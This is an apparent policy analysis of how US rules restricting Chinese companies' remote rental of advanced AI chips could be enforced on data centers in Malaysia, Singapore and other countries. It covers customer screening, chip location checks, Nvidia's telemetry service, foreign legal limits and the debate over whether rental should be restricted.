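The 2024 proposal is clearer than any of these plans about what a reseller must ask its own customers. The plans were mostly written for providers that deal directly with AI developers.

### How compute differs from money

Checking customers should be easier for large AI clusters than for payments because there are far fewer of them. Egan and Heim note that a customer who wants thousands of scarce chips usually has to request them in advance and negotiate with a sales team. So the provider has time to check the customer before the work starts, and it can afford to, since a $50,000 investigation would add less than 0.3 percent to the $17.5 million rent for the Malaysian cluster. Financial firms spent an estimated $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022, largely because they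 have so many customers and transactions to watch.

A provider can also stop a rental that turns out to be illegal. A training run takes weeks or months, and the provider can shut off access at any point, whereas a bank that discovers a suspicious payment a week later may find that the money is gone. But the customer still keeps any partly trained model it has already downloaded.

Banks have an advantage because a wire transfer is supposed to name the sender and the recipient, and every bank along the route can screen those names. Computing jobs don't come with the end user's name, so the Owner sees only the Reseller's account.

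Providers have no shared record of customers either. If a restricted company rents 700 H100s from each of three clouds under three names, each provider sees only its own contract. Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare customers using private set intersection, which finds the names two lists have in common without revealing the others. They warn that US antitrust law might restrict such sharing between competitors. The method also finds only matching entries, so three subsidiaries with different names would not match unless the providers had already traced them to the same parent.

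A customer's purpose is harder to check than its name, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which prevents even the provider from seeing a customer's data. To tell training from other work, Egan and Heim would start with what the provider already knows, such as how the customer wants the chips connected. Purpose matters less for the November 2026 rule than for a safety rule about dangerous models, because the license requirement depends mostly on who the customer is. It still matters when a company claims the exception for recommender systems or trains a model on a restricted company's behalf.

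Ownership can also change after the check. The three-year renewal in banking would be much too slow for compute, since a new owner could finish training a model before the next check. Megaspeed changed owners in the same year it took its present name. A provider could require customers to report a change of owner within days, and could repeat the check before each large increase in capacity. But a dishonest customer wouldn't report the change, so the provider would still have to watch for it.

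## How can a regulator find out who is using a data center?

A provider can check its own contracts and logs when it suspects a customer, but a regulator has to get them from someone else. To apply the November 2026 rule to a data center, BIS needs to know which chips are inside, how many of them each customer can use, and who ultimately owns each customer. These facts are usually in different records, many of which belong to private companies abroad.

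### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What investigators can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping and end-user records | Which chips went to which buyer, and the declared destination | Where the chips went later, and who rents them |
| Company registers | Directors and registered shareholders | Who controls the company through other people or private agreements |
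| Contracts and bills | The paying customer, the number of chips and the dates | A reseller's own customers |
| Electricity use | Roughly how many chips are running, and when | Whose programs they are running |
| Network traffic | The amount of data and the addresses at each end | Encrypted content, and users behind another firm's connection |
| Chip telemetry (readings that hardware sends about itself) | Whether the chips are working, and how hard | The tenant's name and owners |
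| Procurement notices | That a public body wants to rent chips, and sometimes from whom | Rentals by private companies, which needn't publish notices |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden customers and false papers | Whether the account is true, until documents confirm it |
| Voluntary disclosures | What a company admits about its own customers | Anything about companies that stay silent |

Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025, according to trade records cited in The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. Bridge Data Centres told lenders in February 2026 that it had reassigned 68.4 megawatts once earmarked for Megaspeed to another cloud provider, Zenlayer. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that capacity could power about 49,000 chips, or 64 times the limit in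 the new rule. Investigators can use such records to estimate the size of a business, but not to identify its users. Zenlayer sells cloud services itself, so a regulator who knows it is the new tenant still doesn't know who will run programs on the chips.

Sales records are more useful for tracing hardware than for identifying who rents it. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that prosecutors in Singapore have charged an executive whose two companies allegedly bought 917 servers in 41 transactions. A rental involves no new shipment to trace, so the closest equivalent is a contract or a monthly bill. In the invented Malaysian case, only the Reseller and the Subsidiary have a contract or bill that names the Subsidiary. An employee of either firm could give it to BIS, so whistleblowers may be especially valuable in rental cases.

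### Why counting the chips is not enough

An inspector can expose smuggling by visiting a data center, counting the machines and comparing their serial numbers with sales records. Earlier in 2026, Indonesian police searched a Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request and found apparently unused server racks without any GPUs, according to an unnamed Indonesian official cited in Anews' *Indonesia raided Megaspeed subsidiary before Nvidia fiasco* (2026). The official alleged that most of the hardware had gone on to China.

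An inspector also has to check that the machines are real. US prosecutors allege that the smugglers in the $2.5 billion server case used replica servers to deceive inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

Suppose an inspector finds all thousand chips in the Malaysian cluster, genuine and running. That is good evidence that nobody has smuggled the chips, but it doesn't show who is logging in. The Parent's engineers work from China, and the racks would look the same if a Malaysian hospital were using them. To identify the Parent, the inspector would need the Owner's account records, the Reseller's contract with the Subsidiary and the Subsidiary's ownership papers. The contract is in the Philippines or Singapore, and the ownership papers are in Singapore.

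Megaspeed cites past inspections in its defense. But Malaysia's trade ministry said in November 2026 that its subsidiary Speedmatrix "has never been cleared", and the ministry is investigating whether any chips left the country, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). Even a complete count of the chips would not show how much of their capacity Alibaba was using, which is what matters under BIS's 50 percent reading.

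### Checking a chip's location remotely

Software can do some of the inspector's work remotely by checking where a chip is. In a typical design, a server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip can't be more than about 100 kilometers away. A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, because slow equipment and indirect routes can only make it seem farther away than it is. Because of those delays, a slow reply could come from a chip that is near or far.

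The method doesn't have to be very precise to detect smuggling to China. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to respond to a server in Singapore. A chip in Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia, might need one or two milliseconds.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia could estimate which country a chip was in from how long the chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. At that point Nvidia had demonstrated the feature only in private, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports a CSET estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Johor Bahru is less than 20 miles from central Singapore, so a check might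 not show whether a chip is in Malaysia or Singapore.

Nvidia says its GPUs have no remote off switch or built-in physical tracker, according to Exame. Its location checks depend on software that the customer installs. A chip may stop reporting because someone moved it abroad or because its server is under repair. Even a perfect location check would not flag the Malaysian cluster, because its chips are where they should be.

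### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence reports

Nvidia released its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, in May 2026 as a free tool for managing data centers. A small program called an agent runs on each server and sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia operates. According to Nvidia, the readings include how busy each chip is, its power use, temperature and errors, and the state of its connections to other chips. The data center's staff see the readings on a dashboard, grouped by site. The agent can't change the machine's settings, and Nvidia has published its code so that customers can check what it collects.

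The service also tests whether a chip is genuine. The chip measures its own software and signs the measurements with a certificate stored on the device, and an Nvidia server compares them with the expected values. The test runs daily or on request, and the dashboard shows whether the chip passed. A replica server should fail because it has no valid certificate. The test works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, can send only ordinary readings.

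On November 6, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had made its Fleet Intelligence service a condition for new cloud partners in Southeast Asia. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require the service for neoclouds outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), but it gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. The service uses telemetry and communication delays to check whether chips are at their authorized locations, and it covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). By comparison, a single planned campus on the Indonesian island of Batam may receive up to 170,000 GPUs.

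Nothing in Nvidia's description of the service suggests that it identifies tenants. The agent collects only data about the machine, not the name on the rental contract, the tenant's owners or the content of the tenant's programs. Tenants can also install the agent themselves. Nvidia might then learn which company signed up, but that company could be a subsidiary like the one in Singapore.

In a bare-metal rental, the tenant controls the server's operating system, where the agent runs, so the Owner may need the Subsidiary's cooperation to keep the agent running. The Owner could require this cooperation in the contract and investigate any unexplained gap in the readings.

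Nvidia's description does not mention any routine reports to BIS. But Nvidia is a US company, and BIS could demand any readings Nvidia keeps, even those from a server in Malaysia. BIS might then learn that a thousand chips had run at full load for three months, which would give it a reason to ask the Owner who was using them.

### Recognizing a training run

Training a large model produces a distinctive pattern of power use and network traffic. All the chips work on the same step, exchange their results and begin the next one, so their power use tends to rise and fall together, with longer dips when the system saves its progress. The load stays high day and night for weeks. Huge amounts of data move between the chips, but very little has to enter or leave the building.

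When a finished model answers users' questions, by contrast, small groups of chips usually handle separate requests, and short messages enter and leave in a steady stream. The load also usually follows the users' day. If the Parent's chatbot ran in Malaysia for subscribers in Europe, its busiest hours would fall in the Malaysian afternoon and evening.

The distinction is less clear in practice. A weather simulation can also keep many chips busy in unison. Some developers use finished models to produce millions of training examples overnight, with no users waiting. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, a model generates many answers and then learns from their scores, so the same job alternates between the two patterns. Heim et al. and BSA disagree about how reliably providers can recognize training, and neither gives an error rate from tests on commercial clusters. A regulator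 should therefore not treat a provider's classification of a job as proof.

The analysis also depends on how detailed the measurements are. A monthly electricity bill can show that a cluster was busy, but not how its power use rose and fell within each training step. A meter for a whole building combines the power use of all the tenants. Readings from each chip are much better, and Fleet Intelligence collects the kind an analyst would need.

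External network traffic is weak evidence of who is using a data center, because a job may produce little of it. A 200-gigabyte model takes about 27 minutes to download at one gigabit per second, and a customer can deliver the training data on hard drives. Engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 did this for a job on 300 rented servers containing up to 2,400 GPUs in total, according to Shilov's *Malaysia investigates Chinese use of Nvidia-powered servers in the country*. Login addresses can reveal more, unless a customer's engineers connect through an office in another country.

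Even a reliable method would identify the work a cluster is doing but not the customer. A regulator applying the November 2026 rule would mainly use it to choose which clusters to investigate.

### What encryption and privacy rules hide

With confidential computing, the customer's data stays encrypted even while the server processes it. The Owner therefore could not check a claim that the Subsidiary was only training a recommender system.

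Even when a customer uses encryption, the Owner knows who pays, how many chips the customer has reserved, when they run and how much data enters and leaves. These facts matter more under § 744.24 than the content of the program. Confidential computing can also help with verification, since Nvidia adapted its test for genuine chips from its confidential computing products.

Privacy laws such as the Stored Communications Act can prevent an operator from sharing information it has. EU data protection law covers data about people, not companies, so a European operator could give BIS the name of a corporate customer more easily than copies of its owners' passports. The customer's name and registration number would often be enough to start tracing its parent company.

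### Usage reports by operators

BIS could avoid much of this investigation by requiring operators to report their large customers. The November 2026 rule does not require this. The AI Diffusion Rule came close for data centers with a standing authorization to receive chips, because the authorized companies would have had to send BIS certain reports. BIS recognized that one company may own a data center while others guard it, own its hardware, protect its systems or use its computing power, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

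A useful report would name the final user, not just the direct customer, and the user's ultimate parent. It would also give the largest number of chips the user can use at once.

BIS could use physical evidence to check the reported totals. Suppose the Owner reports customers for only 600 of its 1,000 chips and says the rest are idle. If electricity use suggests that all of them are running at full load, about 560 kilowatts are unexplained, and the Owner may have left out a customer. Telemetry could show the same discrepancy more precisely. But such measurements would not reveal a false name in the report, so BIS would also need to check some customers' ownership papers.

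### BIS's staff, money and legal powers

Peters (2026) told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that BIS's enforcement unit had $87 million in fiscal year 2025 and that its resources were "spread thin". The unit's budget for 2026 is $122 million, according to *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026). That is less than 3 percent of what Megaspeed spent on Nvidia hardware, and it must cover all the goods BIS controls. Kessler, who heads BIS, asked for $301 million for 2027, which would increase the unit from 299 positions to 669. He said its officials had more cases and leads than they could handle.

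BIS had 25 enforcement officials abroad in July 2026 and wanted 65. A year earlier it had 12 export control officers abroad, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Congress.wiki's summary of a 2025 bill (2025) puts the number at 11 and mentions checks in 60 countries. The 2025 and 2026 counts may not cover the same jobs, but the overseas staff has grown from a very low level.

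BIS does not seem to have published how many foreign data centers or customers the new rule could affect. The limit of 758 H100s is low, however. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they need only about 1.1 megawatts, while the planned campus in Batam would have 360 megawatts. Twenty-five officials can't watch every site of that size, especially as they also have to check exports of machine tools, aircraft parts and much else.

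ECRA lets BIS subpoena documents and testimony. This works well against Nvidia or a US server builder, but a US court can enforce a subpoena only against a company under its jurisdiction. The Owner, a Singapore company with no US office, might ignore a subpoena unless it feared losing its supply of chips.

The Megaspeed investigation shows how long this work can take. Commerce opened it in 2024 and visited Megaspeed with the Singapore authorities in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Megaspeed did not go on the Entity List until November 2026. The Parent needs only three months to train its model. The US government has charged 17 people in six chip investigations under the Trump administration, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, but the charges concern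 alleged smuggling.

BIS began to study rentals more systematically in the summer of 2026, when its enforcement unit started a review a few days after the White House accused Moonshot. Bloomberg reported on the review on August 7. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the review was building one list of countries with black markets that send chips to China and another of countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. Such lists can help BIS decide where to send its officials, but they don't identify customers.

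### Screening 20,000 accounts

Checking every account automatically would be one way to save staff. Suppose a cloud provider has 20,000 accounts, of which restricted companies control 40. Its software compares names, addresses, payment details and login locations. It catches 90 percent of the restricted accounts and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others:

Restricted accounts flagged: 40 × 90% = 36

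Permitted accounts flagged: 19,960 × 2% ≈ 399

Only about 8 percent of the 435 accounts the software flags are restricted. The software is fairly accurate, but permitted accounts outnumber restricted ones by so much that even a small error rate makes most of the flags false alarms. It also misses four restricted accounts.

If an investigator needs two working days per flagged account, the 435 accounts would take 870 days, or about four people working for a year. Checking fifty such providers would take about 200 investigators, equal to two-thirds of the positions in BIS's enforcement unit. Providers would therefore have to do most of this work.

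A second check could reduce the burden. If the provider asked the 435 flagged customers for ownership papers, and this check had the same error rates as the first, about 32 restricted accounts and 8 permitted ones would remain flagged. This estimate assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated, but a well-prepared subsidiary might pass both.

Large customers are much easier to screen because there can't be many of them. A data center with 100,000 H100s has room for at most 131 customers that each rent 758 or more. Suppose it has 131 and 20 of them are restricted. This share is much higher because Chinese groups are such important clients in this market. The same software would flag 18 restricted customers and about 2 permitted ones, so nine out of ten flags would be correct. Investigating the flagged customers would take 40 working days.

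The provider could investigate all 131 customers by hand. At $50,000 per customer, this would cost about $6.6 million, compared with about $1.75 billion a year in revenue from renting out 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each. Real data centers may have far fewer customers of this size, since a single customer such as Tencent can lease as many chips as this whole data center holds.

Resellers make the problem even harder, because one large account may contain hundreds of small customers or a single restricted customer. A provider could ask each reseller to name every client with more than, say, 100 chips. It could then ignore most small clients if BIS applies the limit separately to each customer group. But if BIS adds all restricted customers together, the small accounts matter too, because the 40 restricted accounts in the example would together exceed the limit if each rented 19 H100s.

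## Can US rules be enforced on data centers in other countries?

If BIS discovers a restricted company behind an account in Malaysia, it can't send anyone to disconnect the servers. The United States claims legal authority over the chips wherever they are, but only the Malaysian authorities can enter the building or order it closed. The United States therefore has to deter the operator with penalties or persuade Malaysia to act.

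### Why US law follows the chip

The foreign direct product rules can extend the EAR to foreign-made products without American parts, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*. An advanced chip also stays under the EAR after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign server, according to the National Law Review.

A Taiwanese company might build servers with chips made in Taiwan and ship them to Johor, Malaysia. According to BIS, the Malaysian owner would need a US license before renting a large enough cluster of them to a Chinese company, even though the servers have never been in the United States.

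Other governments have resisted US attempts to enforce its rules abroad. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment made with American technology. Britain forbade several companies to comply, a Dutch court ordered another to deliver its goods to the Soviet Union, and Reagan withdrew the measures within months. Defiance was easier because European factories could make much of the equipment themselves, whereas Malaysia has no such substitute for Nvidia's best chips.

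### What the United States can withhold or seize

| Measure | What the operator or country could lose | Effect on servers already running |
|---|---|---|
| BIS refuses licenses for new chips | Expansion and newer hardware | None at first |
| BIS puts the operator on the Entity List | Hardware, software and spare parts from suppliers that obey US law | They become harder to maintain |
| BIS fines the operator | Money or property that US authorities can reach | None |
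| The US government penalizes the host country | Access to chips, and possibly sales of unrelated goods to the United States | None, unless the host government acts |

Courts generally refuse to collect another country's penalties, so US authorities can usually enforce a fine against a Singaporean or Malaysian company only by seizing its assets. These might include a balance in a US bank or a shipment passing through an American port, but a small operator can avoid having either.

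In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. Of these, import restrictions could hurt an exporting economy like Malaysia's most, but they would need a legal basis other than the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which covers exports. Foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion could face Entity List designations and temporary export bans. BIS does not explain what counts as tolerating evasion, so a government with no law against renting chips to Chinese companies could be accused of it just for applying its own law.

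The Entity List has already had an effect beyond its legal scope. A listing mainly restricts the supply of goods, software and technology, so a landlord that provides a listed company with only floor space and electricity might not violate it. But after BIS listed Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia's investment agency prepared to advise every data center operator not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026).

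### Malaysia's export permits and planned disclosure law

Malaysia regulates the movement of chips much more than their use. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to export, reexport or transship high-performance US AI chips from or through the country. Malaysia can therefore act under its own law if Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, sent chips abroad without a permit. But trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on November 12 that he could not see what law he would use to investigate the company if it had bought GPUs for its own data centers, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). His ministry is still investigating whether any chips left the country.

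Malaysia now plans to make data center operators disclose their identities, locations, GPU imports and electricity use, as well as the identities of very large customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. Johari has offered to give US authorities information about particular facilities on request. The disclosure requirement will cover only GPUs under US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). The Digital Ministry expects to present the bill to Parliament in 2027, so the law is unlikely to help BIS before the license deadline on February 17.

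Electricity figures alone would reveal little about whether a cluster exceeds the US limit. Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts and a B200, a Blackwell chip, at 1,000. If the GPUs in a data center draw 700 kilowatts, there could be 1,000 H100s or 700 B200s. The National Law Review estimates a B200's TPP at 36,000, which gives:

1,000 H100s: 1,000 × 15,832 = 15,832,000

700 B200s: 700 × 36,000 = 25,200,000

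Real readings are less precise, because chips don't always run at their rated power and the meter also counts cooling and other equipment. Malaysia would need to know the chip models, but Johari has not said whether operators must report models or serial numbers, or whether officials will inspect the sites.

Malaysia has a lot to lose from a dispute with either the United States or China. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The United States was the largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit, and China and Singapore each contributed around 38 billion. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian bank, expect demand to shift toward US customers and operators without links to China, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s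 data centres towards American giants* (2026). If they are right, the government will have more reason to satisfy BIS.

### Singapore's fraud investigations

Singapore has mostly used its laws against false statements. It is investigating Megaspeed over suspected false declarations about server transactions. A company that told its suppliers the truth about a Chinese customer would not have committed this offense, even if it lacked a US license.

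According to CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls*, two Singapore ministries said they do not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' export controls. But the ministries promised to act against those who "flout our laws", meaning Singapore's. So BIS has to find a violation that Singapore recognizes too.

Singapore has also had difficulty getting help from the United States. Digital Minister Josephine Teo said in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* that Singapore began its Megaspeed investigation in February 2025 and learned of BIS's interest only around June. Singapore wanted information from Super Micro, which it believed was involved in the server transactions, but received very little. The Straits Times' *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking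 ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* reports that the Home Affairs Ministry says the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help despite repeated requests. Teo said law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information. Still, BIS will need Singapore's help to trace the owners of companies registered there, and Singapore has reason to expect help in return.

Dependence on US supply affects even companies with no Chinese customers. Singtel, Singapore's largest telecom company, rents GPUs mainly to local public agencies and researchers. It has installed 4 of a planned 6 megawatts and says it will seek the necessary licenses, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*. According to the same newspaper's *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, suppliers including Nvidia have reportedly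 paused or reduced shipments to Singapore while they study the rule, though the government calls the reports unconfirmed. Teo and the head of BIS have agreed to work on arrangements for "trusted access".

### Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates

Thailand's main law on dual-use goods, from 2019, is meant to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, so it probably gives officials little power over who rents a server. Indonesia has long lacked a comprehensive export control law for dual-use goods, but its police can assist foreign investigators, as they did by searching a Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request. If suppliers avoid the two countries, both could lose investment, including the campus planned in Batam, Indonesia.

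The US government cites the rapid growth of Brazil's data centers and Huawei's cloud business there as reasons for listing Brazil, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). It does not accuse Brazil of deliberately diverting chips. Brazil set up a task force under two ministers and stressed that the rule requires authorization for sales but does not ban them. It is also preparing tax incentives for data centers and could require recipients to disclose their customers.

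The US rule could affect projects such as a data center complex in Pecém, in northeastern Brazil, that has links to ByteDance. Whether the complex needs a license to serve ByteDance could depend on the exception for recommender systems. Brazilian officials have not ruled out contesting the rule, but they acknowledge that the United States has broad control over the supply of AI chips, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*.

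BIS can also reward countries. In 2023 it put the United Arab Emirates on a long list of destinations that needed a license for advanced chips, reproduced in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). In July 2026 it moved the UAE to a more favorable group, but the approvals of the Emirati companies G42 and Core42 are only temporary, so the UAE government has a strong reason to keep cooperating. The UAE has its own export control law, but like the others it mainly covers goods and technology that leave or pass through the country.

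### Different rules for companies in the same building

Ramkishen Rajan, an economist at the National University of Singapore, told The Business Times that two companies in the same Singapore building could "face quite different rules" because the five-country license requirement exempts US-owned companies. ABES, which represents about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology companies, says the rule could disadvantage local firms relative to American subsidiaries.

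Letting American companies get chips faster than local firms makes the rule easier to enforce. A US parent has assets and executives within reach of US courts, so BIS can penalize it for what its subsidiary does in Malaysia. If American companies gain market share as a result, more of the region's computing power will belong to companies that BIS can fine. The faster access also puts local firms at a disadvantage, including those with no restricted customers.

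Brazil or another country could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). But the United States has long argued that WTO panels may not second-guess its national security measures, and the WTO has not had a working appeals body since 2019. A complaint would probably have more political than legal effect.

### What if the demand moves to Europe?

European Union, British and Japanese export laws generally apply when someone ships goods abroad, or sends software or technology abroad or makes it available there. Under the EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation, for example, making controlled software available electronically to people outside the EU is an export. A customer who only uses a chip's computing power receives neither the chip nor the technology for making it, so an ordinary rental is probably not an export under any of these laws.

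The EU regulation also covers "technical assistance", and a prosecutor might argue that this includes cloud services. However, the regulation restricts such assistance only for certain military and weapons uses, so it would not restrict renting chips to a Chinese company for an ordinary chatbot.

The November 2026 rule still applies, because § 744.24 covers American chips in Europe too. Moonshot reportedly discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell GPUs there. If these were B200s, the smallest such cluster would have:

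8,000 × 36,000 = 288,000,000 TPP

That is 24 times the limit. But location alone doesn't mean that most European buyers need a license, so BIS would first have to learn about the Chinese customer from the chip seller, the operator or its own investigation. In Malaysia, BIS reviews most sales to non-US companies.

Established European operators often have US customers, lenders or subsidiaries, so fines can threaten them more than they would a small Singapore company. EU law also doesn't forbid them to comply. The EU's blocking statute bars companies from obeying certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but it does not list the chip controls. But BIS would find it harder to threaten the host governments, since penalizing Germany or France over one data center could endanger cooperation on other export controls.

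### Handing customer records to an American supplier

Most Malaysian operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, according to Royce Tan, an MBSB Research analyst quoted in The Jakarta Post. These duties resemble bank secrecy, but they usually come from contracts, so an operator can ask a client for permission to disclose its details and include a disclosure clause in the next contract. A client hiding a Chinese parent company has good reason to refuse, but its refusal would be a warning sign.

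Data protection law is harder to change by contract. In the EU, a company can process personal data to meet a legal obligation only if the obligation comes from EU or member state law, so a US license rule doesn't count. A European operator would have to show that it has a legitimate interest in sending information about its customers' owners to a chip seller, and that this interest outweighs the owners' privacy.

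A data center operator may not need to send the seller its customers' names, because § 744.24 requires the seller to learn about the data center's checks and its customers' ownership. The operator could give the seller a table listing each customer anonymously with the country of its ultimate parent, and have an independent auditor check the table against the full records. BIS has not said whether this would be enough. Tan suggests a confidential reporting system run for the authorities, which would also keep commercial secrets from suppliers.

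### China's countermeasures

China's Commerce Ministry said on November 17 that it would take countermeasures if the United States persisted with the remote-access restrictions, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. The Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*).

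China already had legal tools to respond with. Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026) describes two decrees that China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in April 2026. Under Decree 835, the Ministry of Justice can find a foreign measure improper and order everyone in China not to comply with it. Foreign companies that help carry out the measure can face asset freezes, trade bans and fines. Chinese companies can also sue anyone who harms them by complying for damages, though it is unclear whether Chinese courts could hear a case against a foreign company with no assets in China.

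Decree 834 adds risks for companies that check their customers. It restricts collecting supply-chain information in China in ways that violate Chinese law. Ordinary due diligence remains legal, but ending a contract to comply with foreign sanctions could lead to an investigation, according to Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction* (2026). A server builder could therefore have trouble in China if it sends investigators there to trace the Parent's owners, but probably not if it searches a Singapore company register.

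China has recently begun to use such powers. On May 2, 2026, it issued its first order under older blocking rules, telling companies not to comply with US sanctions on five Chinese refiners accused of buying Iranian oil. It argued that the sanctions improperly restricted trade between Chinese companies and third countries, according to Global Times' *MOFCOM issues a ban*. The same argument would apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia. In August, China also put a US compliance testing company on a countermeasures list, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026). *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US government has since warned American companies that six new Chinese decrees put them at risk.

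As of early December, China appears not to have issued a blocking order against the chip rule. Such an order could easily harm the companies it was meant to protect. If China forbade the Parent to disclose its ownership for US purposes, the Owner would lack that information, and its supplier might refuse to ship more chips. The Owner would then probably drop the Subsidiary. China therefore has more to gain from targeting large American suppliers with business in China, such as server builders, than from punishing Malaysian data centers that its own companies want to use.

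### Where the threat to cut off chips stops working

Being refused future chips is a serious threat to a cloud company that plans to grow. The National Law Review puts the B300's total processing performance (TPP) at 54,000, about 3.4 times the H100's. An operator that can't buy the newer chip would have to compete with rivals that get far more computing power from each chip. Lenders are also unlikely to finance an expansion if the operator may never receive the hardware.

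The threat of losing future supply is much weaker against an owner that already has all the chips it wants. Suppose the Owner in the Malaysian case has no plans to replace its thousand H100s. It would still earn about $17.5 million a year by renting them out. Being cut off would cost it no new business, though repairs might become harder. If restricted companies pay more than other customers, the Owner might do better by serving them until the chips wear out.

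Operators can also look for other suppliers. A Malaysian analyst expects cloud companies to buy GPUs from more than one vendor. Switching from Nvidia to AMD would not avoid US controls, because the same controls cover AMD's advanced chips. Huawei's chips could make an operator less dependent on the United States, and Malaysia's planned disclosure law might not cover them. But Huawei is a poor substitute for now, because China itself is short of AI chips and BIS has warned companies worldwide against using Huawei's.

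Once BIS has restricted a company's chip purchases, it has less left to withhold. Megaspeed can no longer count on buying Nvidia hardware, so the threat of losing access gives it little reason to disconnect a Chinese customer from chips it already has. Megaspeed's landlords can cut off its electricity, and they may be easier to influence because they may want American cloud companies as tenants. Speedmatrix reportedly ran chips for Alibaba at a data center belonging to YTL, a Malaysian group. YTL denies that its facilities helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers and says the November rule does not affect its business of leasing space and power.

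## Should remote access be restricted at all?

Threatening to cut off data centers reduces American chip sales and strains relations with governments whose help BIS needs. The November 2026 rule is worth that harm only if renting gives Chinese companies something they can't easily get elsewhere, and if stopping the rentals does more good than monitoring them. Most people on both sides of this debate want a lasting American lead in AI.

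### The case for leaving rental open

A company that rents a chip, unlike one that buys it, loses access when the owner closes the account. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) explains why this dependence may be worth preserving. Washington could quickly stop rentals to Chinese companies if Chinese AI became more threatening, but it "can pull this lever only once". After that, Chinese companies would plan without American chips, and Washington could no longer use the threat of a cutoff.

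Oracle's cancellation of a lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent is some evidence that restricting remote access works. Oracle cancelled the lease in early November after US officials raised concerns, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. No rule yet required Oracle to cancel. The evidence is limited, though, because Oracle is a large American company and Tencent had signed under its own name.

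Rental may also let the United States see what Chinese developers are doing. Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor customers' work, but Tan notes that they have the technical ability to do so. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from US providers about foreigners abroad. Tan calls the value of this intelligence an open question. Its value is probably much lower if the provider is a Singapore company and a reseller has hidden the customer's name.

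The economic argument against restrictions is that they create competitors. Nvidia contends that access to American computing power keeps foreign developers tied to American technology. CNAS (2025), a report by the think tank Center for a New American Security, predicts that the country that deploys the most computing power worldwide will have great influence over the rules for using it. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the AI Diffusion Rule could produce a rival set of AI technologies led by China.

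Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, argues that export controls have already persuaded Chinese companies to invest in suppliers they can rely on, and that Huawei has gained most. Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, whose supporters include corporations. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* adds that restricting remote access would probably hold back AI development in the United States as well.

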